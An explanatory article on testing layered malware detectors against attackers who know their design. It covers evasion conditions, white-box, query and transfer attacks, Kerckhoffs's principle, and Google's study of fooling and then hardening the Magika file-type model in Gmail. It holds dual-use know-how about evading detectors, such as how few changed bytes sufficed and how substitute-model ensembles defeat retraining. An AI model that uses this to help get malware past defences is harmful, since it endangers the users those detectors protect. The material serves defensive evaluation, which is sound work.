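# How to evaluate layered malware detectors against attackers who know their design

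## How layered malware detection works and what counts as evading it

Malware is software written to do harm, such as ransomware and spyware. A malware detector examines a file and labels it malicious or benign. Most antivirus products do this with a layered pipeline, in which several components examine the file in different ways and the product combines their results into one decision.

Attackers respond by altering a malicious file until the pipeline lets it through. A common defence is to add another component, trained to detect files that look altered. An evaluator has to attack this component to find out whether it works, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who doesn't know about the component will often trigger it by accident, so an attacker who knows the design and can target all the components together provides a much harder and more informative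 test of the detector.

The number of files these systems must handle explains much of their design. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud antivirus engines receive around seven million malicious Windows programs every week. The paper's pipeline, also called SLIFER, was built to study how layers behave together. Vendors publish little about their own pipelines, so SLIFER is a convenient example for following a file through the layers.

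### One file, three layers

When a user downloads a Windows program, the pipeline first checks it against signatures. A signature combines a pattern that analysts have extracted from known malware, such as a sequence of bytes or a telltale piece of text, with a condition for raising the alarm. SLIFER has about 2,700 such rules from public collections. Many products also keep an allowlist, a set of fingerprints of well-known legitimate programs. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) consider this list essential for limiting false alarms. Signature matching is quick, and it is reliable on malware that analysts have seen before. It does badly on new variants, which malware authors produce to evade it.

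If no signature matches, the system moves on to static analysis, which examines the file's structure and code without running it. A feature extractor turns the file into a list of numbers that describe its header fields, the outside functions it imports, and how often each byte value occurs. A machine-learning model then turns these numbers into a score. He, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* that static methods are the most common in the field, mainly because they use fewer resources than running the file.

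Some behaviour shows only at run time, because a program may download its harmful part later or unpack it in memory. A file that passes the static layer therefore goes to dynamic analysis. The system runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or an emulator (software that imitates a computer) and records its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the sites it contacts. Another model then scores the record. Dynamic analysis can still miss malware, because sandboxes stop after a time limit and some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there.

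Layered detectors run their fastest layers first because the layers differ so much in speed. On malicious files in the SLIFER tests, signature matching took about 0.03 seconds on average, the main static model 0.15 and the emulation layer 2.4. SLIFER stops at the first alarm, so most malware never reaches the emulator, and the average total time for a malicious file was 0.2 seconds. A benign file normally raises no alarm and has to go through every layer, which took 6.3 seconds on average, with wide variation. Microsoft documents a similar ordering for its Defender Antivirus: light models on the user's device classify files within milliseconds, cloud models that examine the full file take seconds, and suspicious files can also go to a sandbox. A designer can save more time by skipping emulation for files that a static model classifies as benign with high confidence, as in the later OBELISK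 pipeline.

### Scores, thresholds and the two rates

A model usually outputs a score, often a probability. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system treats files that score above it as malicious.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how a blocking threshold let new ransomware run. On 24 October 2017 a user in St Petersburg downloaded the ransomware, which was disguised as a Flash update. A cloud model put the probability of malware at 81.6%, below the default blocking threshold of 90%, so the file ran. Meanwhile a sandbox executed a copy, and a model that combined static and behavioural evidence put the probability at 90.7%, just above the threshold. Fourteen minutes after the first encounter, the service blocked the file for the tenth customer to download it, but the previous nine already had the ransomware.

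A threshold of 80% would have saved the first victim. The argument against it is all the legitimate programs that would also score above 80%. Invented counts make the trade visible, for a test with 1,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files:

| Threshold | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 850 of 1,000 | 20 of 10,000 | 85% | 0.2% |
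| 80% | 920 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 92% | 1% |

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Even a false-positive rate of one per cent can produce more false alarms than detections, because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary computer. If 1,000 of a million files are malicious, the lower threshold in the table would give 920 detections and 9,990 false alarms.

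If an alarm from any one layer is enough to flag a file, each added layer can catch more malware but can also flag more benign files. On one of the two SLIFER datasets, the main static model alone detected 75% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 0.28%, while the full pipeline detected 89% with a false-positive rate of 6.4%. Much of the pipeline's apparent gain came from allowing more false alarms. When Ponte and colleagues re-tuned the thresholds to give the systems similar false-positive rates, the static model detected 95% at a rate of 7.1%, and the pipeline detected 92% at 6.1%.

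Some files crash a layer. The emulation layer failed on 39% of the files in the other SLIFER dataset. A researcher can discard such files, but a working product has to return an answer. Counting the failures as malicious would have raised the pipeline's false-positive rate on that dataset from 4.1% to 38%, so Ponte and colleagues recommend passing a failed file to the next layer and labelling it benign if no layer can analyse it. This is sensible for users, but it means that the pipeline sometimes labels a file "benign" because no layer could analyse it, and an evaluator needs to know how often that happens.

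### Adding a detector for altered files

An adversary detector estimates whether someone has altered a file to fool the classifier, whereas every layer described so far estimates whether the file is malicious.

The classifier is usually called *f* and the adversary detector *g*. For a file *z*, *f(z)* is 1 for malicious or 0 for benign. *g(z)* is a suspicion score, and *g* flags the file when that score exceeds a threshold τ. There are various ways to train *g*. In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained it to learn what most files look like and treat files that don't fit as altered. Plenty of legitimate software is also unusual, so they accept that *g* will flag a small portion of unaltered files.

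The combined detector keeps the label from *f* if *g(z)* ≤ τ, and returns "malicious" if *g* flags a file that *f* also labels malicious. The harder case is a file that *f* labels benign but *g* flags. Li and colleagues return "not sure" for such a file and call for further analysis. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, distinguish two policies, conservative and deferred.

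Suppose *f* labels an Android app benign, but *g* gives it a score of 0.8, which exceeds τ = 0.5. In conservative mode, the system labels the app malicious and blocks it. This is a correct detection if the app is altered malware and a false positive if it is a legitimate app with odd code. In deferred mode, the system leaves the app unlabeled and sets it aside for further analysis, perhaps by a slower tool or a human analyst, and the evaluator excludes it from the score.

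The choice of mode can change the reported figures substantially even when *f* and *g* stay the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator tests 1,000 altered malicious files. The classifier catches 600, and *g* flags 300 of the remaining 400. In conservative mode the detection rate is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. In deferred mode the 300 flagged files are excluded, and the rate is 600 out of 700, or about 86%. Now add 1,000 benign files, of which *f* wrongly labels 10 malicious and *g* flags another 50. The false-positive rate is 6% in conservative mode and about 1% in deferred mode (10 out of 950). But deferred mode also leaves 350 files in a queue for somebody to deal with, so its results are hard to interpret without the size of the queue.

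### The condition for evasion

In both modes exactly 100 malicious files got through in that example, because the condition for evasion does not depend on the mode. Write *z′* for the altered file. It evades the defence when

- *f(z′)* = 0, so the classifier labels it benign;
- *g(z′)* ≤ τ, so the adversary detector does not flag it;
- *z′* still does the harmful work of the original.

A file that gets past *f* but triggers *g* has not evaded the system, even in deferred mode, where it has not yet been detected either. For a longer pipeline, the first two conditions generalise to requiring that the whole system's final decision be benign.

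The third condition is hard to check because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the original and altered files as equivalent if they pass the same suite of automated tests, though the suite can miss differences it doesn't test for. The paper also asks evaluators to state what changes the attacker can make, whether the altered file would look plausible to a human inspector, and whether it would survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. Without these checks, an evaluation may count an attack as successful even though the file is broken or a trivial filter would have caught it.

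A detector's verdict can also change over time. The ransomware in Microsoft's account evaded the product at 11:17 but no longer did at 11:31. Whether that counts as an evasion depends on what the vendor promises. It plainly was one for the nine people who had already run the file, and a test that records only the final verdict would miss it.

### Feature space and problem space

Many published attacks never produce a file because they change only the list of numbers that the model takes as input. The set of all such lists is called the feature space, and the set of real objects, here actual programs, is called the problem space. The word "sample" can refer to a member of either. The feature extractor, written φ (phi), converts a file *z* into its list of numbers, *x* = φ(*z*). In a simple Android detector, each number might be 1 if the app has a certain property, such as requesting a certain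 permission, and 0 if it does not.

An attack in feature space changes the numbers directly until the model's label flips, while an attack in problem space has to change the program. Feature-space attacks are convenient because, for many models, an attacker can calculate which numbers matter most. Turning such an attack into a change to the program is difficult, and Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Different programs can share the same list of numbers, and some lists match no program, so φ generally has no inverse.

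Adversarial numbers therefore need not correspond to any adversarial malware. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) draws this distinction for Windows programs because finding a file that matches the numbers is close to impossible, and even a file that seems to match them may fail to evade detection. In practice, attackers have to make do with an approximate match, so such a file may not have the numbers they wanted. Li and colleagues point out that building a file from the desired numbers by an approximate method and then extracting its features again gives different numbers. Part of the cause is what Pierazzi and colleagues named side-effect features. Code that an attacker adds to change one number usually changes others, and some of those changes may push the score back towards malicious.

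Malware detectors are still not safe, because attackers can cross this gap. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of altered apps that evaded both a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) concludes that methods for generating altered malware should work on programs from the start.

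A successful feature-space attack shows that the model has a weak spot, but not that a working program can exploit it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attack only in feature space, to keep the evaluation controlled, and rely on an approximate mapping from earlier work to connect their results to real apps. Their success rates are evidence about the first two parts of the evasion condition, but they largely assume the third. A failed feature-space attack is also weak evidence that the detector is robust, because evaluators often cap the number of features an attack may change, while a real alteration, including its side effects, can change far more and still leave the program working.

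### Kinds of attack

The literature sorts attacks by what the attacker knows and by how the attacker gets feedback.

In an **oblivious attack**, the attacker does not know that *g* exists and only tries to make *f* label the file benign, so *g* may well flag the result. In an **adaptive attack**, the attacker knows about *g* and looks for a file that satisfies both *f(z′)* = 0 and *g(z′)* ≤ τ. This search is harder because a change that helps the file evade *f* can increase *g(z′)*.

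In a **white-box attack**, the attacker has full details of the models, including their parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test the worst case. It classifies adaptive attacks as a type of white-box attack. In practice, however, an attack can be adaptive without being white-box, because an attacker who knows that a pipeline contains an adversary detector can design the attack accordingly without having any of the detector's parameters.

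A **query attack** submits files to the target and uses the responses to decide what to try next. Some systems return a score, so the attacker can see whether a change helped a little. Others return only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against machine-learning classifiers in general. Even that many can take a long time if the pipeline has a slow layer. Ponte and colleagues measured about 8.1 seconds of emulation per file in their 2026 experiments. At that rate, 1,000 queries that all reach the emulator would take more than two hours for one piece of malware.

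A **transfer attack** avoids most of that effort. The attacker prepares the altered file against a substitute model that they can study freely, then tries it on the real target. It works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. A failure may be due to the substitute, so it is weak evidence of how well the target would withstand an attacker with better access.

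## Why the attacker is assumed to know the design, and what may stay secret

Before running these attacks, an evaluator has to decide what the attacker knows. Evaluators conventionally assume that the attacker knows how the whole defence works and lacks only a small secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Security engineers took this convention from military cryptography, where it dates from 1883. Most of the reasoning also applies to malware detectors, but a trained model has no obvious key, so it is less clear what the secret should be.

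### Kerckhoffs and the captured codebook

In January 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. He wanted the French army to give up its code dictionary, a book that listed numbers or groups of letters to use in place of words and phrases.

His argument starts from how long a cipher must last and how many people use it. Almost any clever scheme is enough for a few people who want to exchange letters for a while, but an army's commanders need a method that will serve indefinitely, and they can't agree on a new one whenever they like.

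Three of the requirements concern convenience: the cipher should work over the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. Kerckhoffs thought everyone accepted those. The disputed ones were that

- the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, even if not mathematically;
- it must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble;
- the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.

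Cryptographers now call the requirement that a cipher stay secure after capture "Kerckhoffs's principle". By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, such as tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, not the key. He worried that too many people had to carry these things. Even if every clerk was honest, the enemy could capture the system in any engagement where one of its holders fought. There was a precedent from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

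Kerckhoffs therefore wanted the war ministry to accept only methods that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also expected openness to make officers better at using ciphers, because people who have learned to break ciphers make fewer mistakes that expose a key.

A cipher's design and its key are both useful to an enemy, and the difference between them is mostly practical. Many people hold the design, it takes years to develop, and replacing it means re-equipping everyone. A key is short, few people need it, and they can replace it quickly. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget the part about replacing keys. Without it the principle loses much of its point, since a key that nobody can change is just another part of the design. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to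 change keys essential, but warned that an army on a long campaign might not manage to do it.

### Shannon's measure of a secret

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the principle into a mathematical assumption. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each possible key. He assumed that the enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the short version, "the enemy knows the system", which is known as Shannon's maxim.

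Shannon anticipated the objection that this assumption is unrealistic because a codebreaker often doesn't know what system the other side is using. One of his replies was that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run realistic, since users must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually. He thought they must expect this even with an entirely new design that the enemy would have no reason to suspect.

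His other reply is more useful to an evaluator. A codebreaker who is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message can give each type a probability and treat the type as the first part of the key, so a secret design has the same effect as a slightly longer key.

This gives a rough measure of how much protection a hidden design provides. A secret with *N* equally likely values has a size of log₂ *N* bits. If an attacker thinks that a vendor's detector follows one of eight plausible designs, the secret is 3 bits long, and the attacker can prepare for all eight. A 128-bit cryptographic key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is far too many to try. A vendor can't do much to lengthen the 3-bit secret, because the number of sensible ways to build a malware detector is limited. The calculation slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, since a really novel design wouldn't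 be among the eight, but Shannon's other reply covers that case.

He also considered a system with only one key, which has no secrecy because the codebreaker has the same information as the intended reader. A cipher protects a message only because the sender might have chosen other keys. A malware detector that is identical for every customer and has no secret part is in the same position as the one-key system once an attacker gets a copy.

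### Open design

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They list eight design principles on a page reprinted in Levchenko's university course slides, *Principles* (2017). One of these is open design: a protection mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. The opposite practice is usually called security through obscurity.

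Saltzer and Schroeder gave reasons for not keeping a design secret that Kerckhoffs had mentioned only briefly. If a mechanism's safety doesn't depend on secrecy, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and sceptical users can check whether it is good enough before relying on it. They also thought it "simply not realistic" to try to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

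This last reason depends on how a product is distributed. It applies to malware detectors, which run on the computers of millions of strangers, but it might not apply to fraud rules that a bank uses only internally.

### Can attackers really get hold of a detector?

Attackers can get access to the products. Vendors of business security software try to avoid selling to criminals, but *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* (Uren, 2025), drawing on a report by the security company SentinelOne, describes an underground market that sells and rents access to such products. Sellers advertise it openly on well-known crime forums. Some offer "semi-private" testing services, which use a firewall to block contact with the security vendor so that a detected file is not sent back for analysis. According to Cyber Daily, criminals also pose as legitimate companies to buy access, and leaked material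 from the ransomware group Black Basta showed its members testing against the products of at least four vendors before launching attacks. The practice has since become more systematic. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to test malware against three vendors' products and saved every result for reuse.

This is strong evidence that serious attackers can run a detector and see what it does, but weaker evidence that they can read its internals. Someone with a rented copy can take apart the components installed on the device, given enough skill and time. But in a product such as Microsoft's, the larger models run in the cloud, and the attacker sees only their answers.

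Attackers can also learn a detector's internals by breaking into the company that makes it or by getting hired there. Uren lists several intrusions at security companies, including two at Kaspersky, in 2015 and 2023. SentinelOne has tracked about 360 fake personas and more than 1,000 job applications from North Korean operatives seeking to work there, some of them on its intelligence engineering team. As Uren describes them, none of these cases involved the theft of a detection model, so they mainly show that attackers have had the opportunity. Theft is often unnecessary, because engineers build pipelines partly from published components that anyone can study, such as the public signature collections in SLIFER.

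Attackers can use what other attackers have learned. Until the authorities seized it in 2025, a service called AVCheck let even malware developers with no laboratory or expertise in detection find out whether antivirus programs would detect their files. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* reports that AVCheck was one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world. The Record quotes Dutch police, who called the related services for disguising malware an "essential step" in deploying it.

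AVCheck pooled test results, not knowledge of how detectors work, but the consequences for a defender are similar because a file that evades one copy of a detector will usually evade every identical copy. Kerckhoffs likewise observed that an enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read every other message in the same key.

An evaluator has good grounds to assume that the attacker knows which layers the pipeline contains, including any adversary detector, and roughly how each one works. Whether it is also reasonable to assume that the attacker has the exact parameters of every model depends on where each model runs and whether anyone has published it. Kerckhoffs's principle alone doesn't show that the white-box worst case is realistic.

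### The case for keeping the design secret anyway

Saltzer and Schroeder noted in a footnote that some people, especially those used to military security, didn't accept open design. These critics agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, but they still wanted to keep the design secret because this might make an attack much harder and, above all, increase the attacker's risk of being caught.

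Keeping a design secret can still slow an attacker. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who saw nothing wrong with secrecy as one more obstacle. The British attack on the German Enigma machine was held up partly because they didn't know how its keyboard was wired to its rotors, which was a fixed part of the design and not part of the key. Bellovin advised designing the system as though the opponent knew it in detail, then keeping it secret if possible, but never relying on the secrecy.

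The argument that attackers risk getting caught while probing a hidden design is now somewhat weaker for malware detectors. An attacker who must learn the design by sending files to the vendor's live service risks revealing those files to the vendor. Firewalled testing services remove that risk for any part of the product that works offline, but not for cloud components.

A vendor might also argue that secrecy only has to last until the next update. French officers argued similarly in 1883 that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for much longer, and that breaking the cipher also exposes later messages in the same key. Likewise, an update to a malware detector rarely changes everything. If the new model has the same architecture as the old one and learned from mostly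 the same files, much of what an attacker knows about the old one will still apply. How much has to be measured by experiment, and the Gmail study below includes some measurements.

A vendor can keep its design secret, but the evaluator should still test against an attacker who knows it. If the test attacker doesn't know the design, the evaluator can't tell whether a good result comes from a strong detector or from the attacker's ignorance. Published defences have often done well in such tests and failed later. If the evaluator tests both with and without knowledge of the design, the difference between the results estimates how much secrecy helps, and the result with knowledge shows how well the detector would work after a leak.

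### Looking for the key in a learned model

The principle lets a defender keep a key secret. A cipher is designed to take a key, but it is unclear which part of a malware classifier would count as one. The candidates are its architecture, input features, training data, and learned parameters, which may number in the millions.

A classifier's parameters are a weaker secret than a cryptographic key, even though they are far longer and retraining from a different random starting point changes them. Trying the wrong key on a well-designed cipher produces gibberish, but an attacker who trains the wrong model gets something that behaves a lot like the right one, because both models must label ordinary files correctly and both learned from similar data. This is why transfer attacks work. The number of possible parameter settings therefore greatly overstates how much an attacker is missing.

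The threshold τ of an adversary detector is easier to change, but it is a poor secret because it has few plausible values. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator sets the threshold to the nearest hundredth, there are about 100 possible values, which is less than 7 bits, and the need to keep false alarms low rules out many of them. The attacker doesn't need to know which value the operator chose, because a file that scores below every plausible threshold will pass anyway.

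Some defenses in other areas of software security do work by keeping a small secret. Operating systems load programs at random memory addresses, so an attacker can't predict where code and data are. Compilers insert random values, called stack canaries, next to sensitive data, and a changed value shows that something has overwritten the memory. In both cases the method is public, and the computer picks a fresh secret each time the program starts.

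Even a proper key can be hard to replace once stolen. Uren recounts that in 2011 Chinese state-sponsored attackers stole the secret values behind the login tokens sold by the company RSA, and the theft was linked to later breaches at three American defence contractors. Those values were cryptographic keys, but they were tied to hardware that customers carried, so they were hard to replace quickly. By Kerckhoffs's standards, that difficulty was also one of the main faults of the code dictionary.

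### What happened when Gmail used a public model

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked part of the pipeline that scans Gmail attachments, then looked for something that could be kept secret to protect it. The researchers were at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

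Gmail first checks an attachment against signatures. If none match, one or more file-type detectors identify its type, and the pipeline sends it to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF or Windows program scanner. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network that Google has released as open source. It reads 1,536 bytes of a file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and gives a probability for each file type. Google says Magika's accuracy lets its specialised document scanners check 11% more files.

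Magika identifies file types and does not detect malware. Its developers never claimed that it could withstand attack, and had said they looked forward to seeing people fool it. Gmail adopted it because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types. This made the malware scanners depend on Magika, because a malicious document that it misidentifies can go to a scanner that doesn't check for that sort of malware.

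Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail was running the public version. They sent several files through Gmail, saw that it behaved like the open-source model, and later confirmed that the parameters were identical. This gave them white-box access to a component of Gmail without breaking into anything. White-box attacks were a practical concern here because anyone with a copy of the public model could have attempted one.

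The main test used 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised at the time. An attack succeeded if it made Magika name the wrong type. When the altered files did not have to open, the researchers needed to change five bytes to succeed on 90% of them, and fewer than three to succeed on over half. They then repeated the attack on seven common formats and required every file to remain valid. This time they needed to change 13 bytes to succeed on 90%, less than 1% of what Magika reads.

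Nasr and colleagues admit that counting changed bytes is a strange way to measure an attack on a malware detector. Nobody looks at a program's bytes, so an attacker who needs to change a thousand can usually do so. The researchers use the count mainly to compare defences. If changing 13 bytes is enough to evade detection, the model is fragile, and a defence that raises the number a lot has probably made the attack harder.

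There is much less evidence that attackers can get a working malicious file through the whole pipeline. The only evidence is one demonstration, in which a malicious PDF also got past signature matching and Gmail's other file-type checks and reached a second account that the researchers controlled. The researchers confirmed that the files in the demonstration still behaved maliciously, but they did not check this exhaustively across formats. The 90% figure is therefore a success rate against the router, and the rate against Gmail as a whole could be a good deal lower.

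### Retraining as a defence

The obvious remedy is for Google to train Magika again from a different random start and run the new model privately, leaving the old one public. Nasr and colleagues tested this and several more elaborate ideas. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training code and the defence, and can collect similar training data, but doesn't have the private model's parameters or any secret used in making it. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. Such an attacker can train substitute models and use them for transfer attacks.

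With one retrained substitute, the attack succeeded 35% of the time at 10 changed bytes. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the white-box attack's 90%, which it reached with only five changed bytes. The gap at ten bytes was therefore presumably a bit wider than 55 percentage points.

Retraining clearly helped the defender, but less than it first appeared to, because the attacker could retrain as well. When the researchers trained more substitute models and prepared files that fooled all of them, the success rate rose back towards that of the white-box attack. Even one extra substitute raised it noticeably. The private model is likely to make the same mistakes that several substitutes share, so an attacker who can't find the secret can target those mistakes instead.

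The same thing happened with the other secrets. A private model with a different architecture was harder to attack using a single substitute, but a varied set of substitutes restored some of the attacker's lost success. The researchers also tried to mislead the attacker by training the public model to respond to small changes in a file differently from the private model, while keeping it accurate. This helped until the attacker used the same method to produce more substitutes.

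A more promising idea was to hide which bytes the private model reads by shifting each of the three segments by a secret distance, up to a few hundred bytes either way. Attacks built on one substitute model with the wrong positions did badly. Using up to 4,096 substitutes, each with its own random positions, raised the success rate above 90%. An attacker who could also query the private model narrowed down the positions and needed less computation.

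If each segment can start in, say, 400 places, there are 64 million combinations, or about 26 bits by Shannon's measure. Finding the right one would take an attacker tens of millions of guesses on average. A few thousand substitutes were still enough because most of the combinations were close to interchangeable. A model that reads from byte 100 gets almost the same input as one that reads from byte 110.

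Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains the model on altered files and doesn't rely on a secret. It helped against changes no larger than those in training, but larger changes still succeeded nearly every time. Training against changes of 10 bytes also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. For a service that handles billions of emails, even the smaller loss would affect a lot of people.

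### A secret that works more like a key

The defence that Google eventually deployed scrambles the bytes before they reach the model. It uses part of AES, a standard public cipher that combines data with a secret key over several rounds. The defender divides Magika's 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16, applies one round of AES to each block, and trains the private model on the scrambled result. The attacker may know all of this except the key.

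Full AES would make the scrambled bytes look random, so the model could learn nothing from them. In the tests, more rounds reduced accuracy sharply, while Nasr and colleagues report that one round reduced it only a little. One round also added less than a microsecond per file. A single round would be far too weak to protect a message from someone who could see both the original and scrambled versions, but the attacker here never sees the scrambled bytes, only what the model does with them.

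This secret fits Kerckhoffs's description much better than the earlier ones because it is short and has an enormous number of possible values. Two random keys also scramble the same file in very different ways, so a substitute model with the wrong key has been trained on data that looks very different. The key is harder to change than a password, because the model learns to read bytes scrambled with one particular key, and a new key requires training a new model. That takes real work, though much less than designing a new detector.

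In the test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with different keys and prepared files that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to the attack, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors. Nasr and colleagues suspect that ordinary misclassification explains some of the remaining successes.

Some of the drop from 90% success at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 comes from keeping the model's parameters private, since only the first attacker had them. A fairer comparison is with the retrained model attacked using many substitutes, where the success rate had returned most of the way to the white-box level. The key still looks valuable by that comparison. The number of substitutes also differed, with 512 used against the key and up to 4,096 against the shifted segments. I expect extra substitutes to help less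 against the key, because two keys have so little in common, but the published result doesn't establish this.

Nasr and colleagues claim that, with a defence like this one, having the open-source version gives an attacker no advantage in preparing successful attacks on the private version. They acknowledge that an attacker can still succeed by obtaining the key and parameters or by sending the deployed system a very large number of queries, and that attacks prepared on entirely unrelated models might also transfer.

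### Should security models be open source?

Magika's public parameters made the white-box attack possible, and Nasr and colleagues accept that releasing the model may have made attacks easier. They still favour openness, because the release also let researchers study a real system and develop a better defence for it. They hope their work will encourage more open-sourcing of security research.

The researchers' own experience supports this only in part. They worked for the company that ran the system, had its permission to test, and could get the fix deployed before they published. An outsider who found the same weakness might have had none of these advantages, or might have chosen to exploit it.

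Google's later approach is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended. The code for the defence is public, alongside Magika, but the production model now differs from the public one and its key is private. The researchers also withheld the source code of their attack to keep it out of real malware campaigns, though universities can ask for it. They could not share the proprietary training data, but offered to help collect similar data.

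## Stating what the attacker knows, sees and may try

Even after assuming that the attacker knows the design, an evaluator must decide which details the attacker lacks, what the product reveals about each file, and how many attempts to allow. A written threat model records these decisions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can test a claim like "our detector resists altered malware" without one. If the claim covers every possible attacker, it is false of every detector, since an attacker who can rewrite the detector's parameters always wins. But if the vendor can decide afterwards which attacks count, no attack can disprove the claim.

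### What to write down

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a layered detector, it helps to split these further.

**The goal** is usually easy to state because it is the condition for evasion. The whole pipeline must let the altered file through, and the file must still do its harmful work. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) sets the same goal for a system that combines a classifier with a second component that monitors queries.

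An evaluation needs to state the attacker's **knowledge** of each layer separately, because an attacker may have one layer's parameters and know almost nothing about the next. Ponte and colleagues, for example, define four attackers by which of the early layers they know. Broader labels can hide a missing case. Rashid and Such test a "gray-box" attacker who has the classifier's training data, a "black-box" attacker who has little beyond the system's outputs, and an adaptive attacker who knows everything. The first two don't know that the added defence exists, so the tests leave out an attacker who knows about the defence but lacks its parameters, which is probably the most common case for a commercial product.

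**Feedback** is what the attacker learns from each submission. It can be a verdict, a score or a result from every layer. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) points out that labels carry much less information about a classifier than probabilities do, and that real applications more often return labels. It also describes a "blind" attacker who can't query the target and has to rely on a transfer attack.

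**Permitted changes** in image research are usually small, so that the picture still shows the same thing, whereas an altered program only has to keep working.

The kinds of changes an attacker may make can affect how a comparison should be read. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows malware detector in two ways. A white-box attacker, who could change the model's input numbers within a fixed limit, succeeded every time against the undefended detector. A black-box attacker, who altered real programs and saw only a score, succeeded 13% of the time. The two attackers made different kinds of changes as well as having different access, so the gap can't be attributed to access alone.

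The same study found that defences trained against the white-box attack gave no protection against the black-box one. The black-box attacker was not bound by the white-box attacker's limit on changes, so this result does not contradict Carlini and colleagues, who hold that a defence which withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones. Their rule applies only when both attackers may make the same changes. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of access should therefore allow both attackers the same changes.

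**The number of attempts** should be stated separately for submissions to the product and computation on the attacker's own machine. A vendor can limit the submissions but not the computation, and Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of computation but not 1,000. They wrote in 2019 that black-box attacks on image classifiers could easily need over 100,000 queries, whereas NIST more recently put the figure for typical methods at under 1,000. The targets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a query limit that seems ample for one attack may be far too small for another.

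The threat model should also list whatever the defender hopes to keep secret. Like Kerckhoffs, Carlini and colleagues want such a secret to be easy to replace. They add that an attacker who can query the system should not be able to extract it. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed set of random numbers that the defender adds to a model's output. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can recover the numbers by subtraction. The adversary detector's threshold τ is not much better, since every answer from the detector narrows down its value.

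### A filled-in example

Fernlock is a fictional product that protects office computers. On the user's device, it checks a program against signatures and then runs a classifier, *f*. An adversary detector, *g*, runs in the vendor's cloud. Fernlock works in conservative mode, so it blocks a program if any layer raises an alarm. The customer sees only "allowed" or "blocked".

| Entry | Fernlock's threat model |
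|---|---|
| Goal | Fernlock allows an altered malicious program, and the program still passes the same behaviour tests as the original |
| Knowledge of the signatures | Complete, because they are stored on the device |
| Knowledge of *f* | Architecture, features, parameters and threshold, all of which are on the device |
| Knowledge of *g* | Its purpose, architecture and training method, but not its parameters or τ |
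| Other knowledge | The blocking rule, and a collection of programs similar to the vendor's training data |
| Feedback, setting A | The final verdict |
| Feedback, setting B | The final verdict and a yes-or-no answer from each layer |
| Permitted changes | Any change to the program file that keeps it working; no tampering with Fernlock, its servers or its training data |
| Attempts | 1,000 submissions per malicious program in each setting, plus a week of computation on one workstation |
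| Secrets | The parameters of *g* and τ; the vendor can retrain *g* within a week |
| Claim under test | At most 5% of the malicious test programs evade Fernlock in either setting |

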